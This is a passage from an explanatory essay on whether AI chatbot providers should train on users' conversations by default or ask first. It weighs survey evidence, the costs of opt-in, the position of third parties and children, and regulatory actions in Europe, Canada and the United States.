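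In the survey, 74% of people said they were not at all or only slightly concerned about a company training on a user's chats, and 9% chose one of the two highest levels of concern. But 25% chose those levels when asked about staff reading chats, and 30% when asked about a model retaining information after the user had deleted the original. Both can result from training, so some people who say they don't mind training may not have thought about what it involves.

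### The case for training by default

Supporters of training by default can argue that real chats improve models in ways other data can't, and that users share the benefit. They can add that filtering keeps the risk small and that anyone who objects can easily leave. If all this is true, it may be fair to train on Dana's chats without asking her first.

Real chats do contain things that people rarely invent. A contractor who writes practice questions may not think of a landlord's letter with the important date halfway down the second page. But a company could get real chats from people who have agreed to share them. WildChat collected more than a million conversations in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. Anthropic also built competitive models while it still asked consumers for permission.

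A supporter of default-on training could reply that a million chats is a small fraction of what a popular assistant handles, and that rare problems appear only in large collections. That is plausible, but earlier experiments on real feedback had mixed results, and none compared chats from people who opted in with chats collected by default. A company could test this by training one model on each. If the model trained on default-collected chats were hardly better, the company would struggle to show under European law that it needed the extra data.

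Users share the benefit in a general way, since they get better models. But Dana benefits no more by contributing than she would by opting out, and the company earns money from users who do either. By the time a model trained on her letter comes out, she may have cancelled her subscription.

Supporters' best answer is that one chat makes almost no difference to a model, so no user has a selfish reason to share it, even if everyone would be better off if most people shared theirs. A default solves this problem without relying on users' generosity. Payment could solve it too. OpenAI already gives free tokens to organisations that share data from its API, and it could offer consumers something similar.

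The risk to any one user is probably small, even though filters miss much of what makes a person recognisable. But if training seriously harmed one user in ten million, a service with a billion users would harm 100 people. Supporters can fairly reply that people accept small risks from many useful services, but people usually know they are taking those risks. Tom's risk is also much higher than that of someone asking for a pancake recipe.

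The claim that people can easily opt out has the least support. Changing the setting is free and takes less than a minute, but most people in both surveys didn't know they could opt out. King and Saade (2026), in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, report that at least two major chatbots offer no opt-out. Gemini users who opt out also lose their chat history, and someone who learns about any provider's setting after a year can't undo the training already done.

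Companies could fix much of this by showing every user the setting in plain words before training on any of their chats. Default-on training would then be much easier to justify, because people who left the setting on would more often be people who didn't mind. Until companies do this, they are treating people who don't know about the setting as if they had chosen to leave it on.

### The case for asking first

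The argument for opt-in begins with how private chats are. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), and 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents rated these conversations as more sensitive than emails. Nearly half had nonetheless asked ChatGPT about their health or wellness, and about a third had discussed their finances.

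Training also puts a chat to a new use. Dana uploaded the letter to get a reply, not to help build a product. King and Saade argue that reusing personal data for training takes it out of the context in which people shared it and undermines their ability to consent.

A defender of default-on training could compare the assistant to a mechanic, who gets better at repairs by working on customers' cars and isn't expected to ask permission to learn. The comparison works better for usage statistics than for the full text of a private letter, because a mechanic doesn't usually keep copies of the papers in a customer's glove compartment for three years or send them to a contractor.

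A more practical objection is that asking doesn't guarantee a considered answer. Many people click whatever closes a cookie notice fastest, and a company can design its question so that "yes" is the large, colourful button. Opt-in still protects people who never answer, and it makes the company responsible for explaining the benefit well enough to persuade people to agree.

Tran and colleagues' experiment raises a different doubt. Participants read 30 short scenarios in which ChatGPT conversations went to an organisation such as a hospital or a technology company, and rated how appropriate this was on a 100-point scale. The scenarios varied in who received the chats, why, and whether the user knew. Ratings were about 4 points lower when the user had not been told than when the user had been asked in advance. Telling users but not asking them made no detectable difference (0.4 points).

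This might suggest that people care more about knowing than about being asked, but it is better evidence that they dislike finding out afterwards than that notice is enough. Ratings were low even when the organisation had asked first, anonymised the chats and removed personal details, with an estimated score of about 41, below the neutral 50. The scenarios also described sharing chats with another organisation, not a provider training on its own users' chats.

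### What opt-in would cost

If few users agree to training, a company has less data, and how much this matters depends on the company's size. If 5% of 100 million users agree, the company still has chats from 5 million people, far more than reviewers could read. A new company with 10,000 users would have chats from only 500. Opt-in could therefore help large companies keep their lead, although a small company could use public collections or pay volunteers.

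Even a large company might run short of chats in a less common language. If only 2,000 of its users write in that language and 5% agree to training, it has 100 volunteers. Those speakers may already get poorer answers, and that might then continue.

The remaining data would probably also be skewed. Suppose 20 in every 100 users mainly ask about their health. If 10% of them agree to training but 30% of other users do, health users make up only about 8% of the volunteers instead of 20%. The company can partly correct this by counting each health user's chats three times. But it can't recover the questions that nobody was willing to share, and those may be the embarrassing ones that a model most needs to be trained on.

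Training by default also produces a skewed sample, because it leaves out most business accounts and the people who care most about privacy. Users' feedback is unrepresentative too, as Meta found with heart reactions. Default-on chats and volunteers' chats are therefore both imperfect samples, and companies have published too little to show how much worse the volunteers' chats would be.

A company could also require new users to choose, with no default, by showing them two equally prominent buttons, one allowing training and one refusing it. More people would probably agree than if they had to find a switch in the settings, and the company would know that each of them had chosen. Anthropic's 2025 pop-up came fairly close to this, but it would have been a much better test of what users wanted if the setting had been left blank.

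### People who never accepted the terms

Both opt-in and opt-out let the account holder decide. This works poorly for everyone else in a chat, because the account holder can't consent for them by choosing a setting.

Suppose Dana writes that her friend Maya has left a violent husband, and asks how to help her find a flat. Maya confided in a friend and would hardly expect a company to train a model on her story. In Europe, she has her own right to object, but she probably doesn't know that the chat exists. The company may also be unable to find the chat if it has already separated it from Dana's account and removed both names.

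Companies can't easily leave out such chats, because people constantly ask about their friends, relatives and colleagues, but they can filter them more strictly. A filter might keep the fact that Maya needs a flat quickly but remove the name of her town and what her husband did. This protects Maya more than asking Dana for consent would. A company that relies on legitimate interest should also weigh Maya's interests separately from Dana's, since Maya gets nothing from the chat and never had a chance to refuse.

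A provider can hold data about a user's friends even if no one mentions them in a conversation. If a user connects their phone's contacts to ChatGPT, OpenAI uploads those contacts, including people who have never used the service. OpenAI does not list contact data among the information it uses to improve its services.

Suppose Dana uploads a colleague's draft appraisal to her personal account and asks for a summary. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, 39% of people who used an assistant at work had shared material they hadn't created. That figure includes text from the internet, so it overstates how often people upload a colleague's work, but 21% had shared documents written by someone else.

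Google tells users to upload only content they have the rights and permissions to use, and to get permission before recording other people. Dana should have followed these instructions, and they may help Google if the colleague complains, but they don't keep the appraisal out of the training data if she ignores them. A business account would normally protect the colleague better, whatever Dana uploads.

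A parent might describe a nine-year-old's behaviour at school to a chatbot and ask whether it could be autism. Parents can make many decisions for a child, but the child may later wish that the diagnosis had stayed private, and by then the parent may have forgotten the chat. Under the GDPR, companies that rely on legitimate interest must give particular weight to children's interests, even if the account belongs to an adult.

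The user may also be a child. OpenAI doesn't allow children under 13 and requires anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission. According to Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), Anthropic allowed only adults to open accounts but did not require them to verify their age. A 12-year-old who enters a false date of birth therefore starts with the adult default, unless the company detects the child's real age. OpenAI now tries to estimate users' ages, partly for this reason.

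The default matters more for this child than for Dana, because a child is less likely to read a policy, find the setting or understand what it does. With opt-in, the child could still press "yes", and that wouldn't be valid consent. But opt-in would keep a child who ignored the question out of the training data, and default-on training would not.

### Regulators in Europe and Canada

In the best-known case, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI in December 2024. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reports that the Garante found OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, and had not given users enough information. No European court has yet decided in this case whether OpenAI had a valid legal ground for the training.

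A court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. As the marketing news site PPC Land explains, the court ruled only on which regulator could impose it, not on whether the training was lawful. When a company has its main European office in one EU country, that country's regulator normally takes the lead. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish company as that office in February 2024, nine months before the Garante made its decision. The court concluded that the Garante should have handed the case to the Irish regulator.

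Legal scholars have criticised the ruling in *Establish, Then Escape?*, arguing that the Irish regulator may have no power over what OpenAI did before it had an Irish office. If so, nobody could punish the company for how it launched ChatGPT in Europe, although Ireland's regulator can examine how OpenAI trains on chats now. A commentator at the Cross-Border Data Forum had doubts about the size of the fine but thought the Garante's findings were "difficult to contest on the merits".

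If a regulator finds that a company trained a model unlawfully, it could do more than fine the company. The European Data Protection Board's opinion mentions erasing the dataset or even the model, where that would be proportionate. Deleting a model that hundreds of millions of people use would be extreme, but the possibility gives companies a reason to establish a legal basis before training starts.

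In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR to confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest for AI training. The proposal gave people an unconditional right to object, whereas under the existing rules a company can refuse if it has compelling reasons. It also included an exception for sensitive data that remains in a training set despite efforts to keep it out. These changes would make training by default legally safer for companies and make opting out easier for people who know they have the right to object.

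Canadian privacy law relies more heavily on consent. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and three provincial regulators investigated how OpenAI trained its early models, including on users' chats. In May 2026 they concluded that the original training of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had broken Canadian privacy laws, including their consent requirements, according to MLT Aikins' *Canadian privacy regulators release landmark joint investigation findings on OpenAI’s ChatGPT*. Most of the training data came from the internet, so the findings are not only about chats, and both models are now old. But the findings show that the same practice can break the law in a country where a company can't justify it simply by citing its own interests.

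### The law in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and no federal rule requires a company to ask adults before training on their chats. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices. In February 2024 it warned that a company might break the law by quietly changing its terms to allow AI training on data it had already collected.

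Under this warning, how a company makes a change matters as much as the default it chooses. Anthropic's 2025 change was fairly safe because the company told users about it and did not train on old chats unless users resumed them. A company that changed its policy without telling users and then trained on years of stored chats would be taking a much greater risk.

Children have more protection. Under the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, services that are aimed at children under 13, or that know a user is that young, generally need a parent's consent before collecting the child's personal information. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, to explain how their chatbots affect children and how they comply with this law. The FTC issued the orders as part of a study, not to investigate a particular offence.

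In October 2026, Curi reported in *Scoop* (2026) that the FTC had gone further and subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The subpoenas are part of a consumer protection investigation and cover privacy policies as well as safety incidents, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* (2026). The FTC could therefore compare what the companies promised with what they did with users' chats. But a subpoena only demands evidence, and the FTC has not accused either company of training on chats without permission.

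California's consumer privacy act goes further than federal law. According to Stanford HAI, it applies to all six companies that King and colleagues studied. A company must tell people why it collects their data, and must ask for consent before using the data for a purpose incompatible with what they would reasonably expect. People can ask to see, correct or delete their data, and can stop a company from selling it. But the act gives them no general right to stop a company from training its own models on their chats, so a company that has clearly disclosed the training can usually do it without their consent.

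California also requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data, and since 2025 its privacy act has stated that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it. If a model could output Dana's address from her landlord's letter, a Californian in her position might therefore have the right to get it deleted from the model as well as the chat log.
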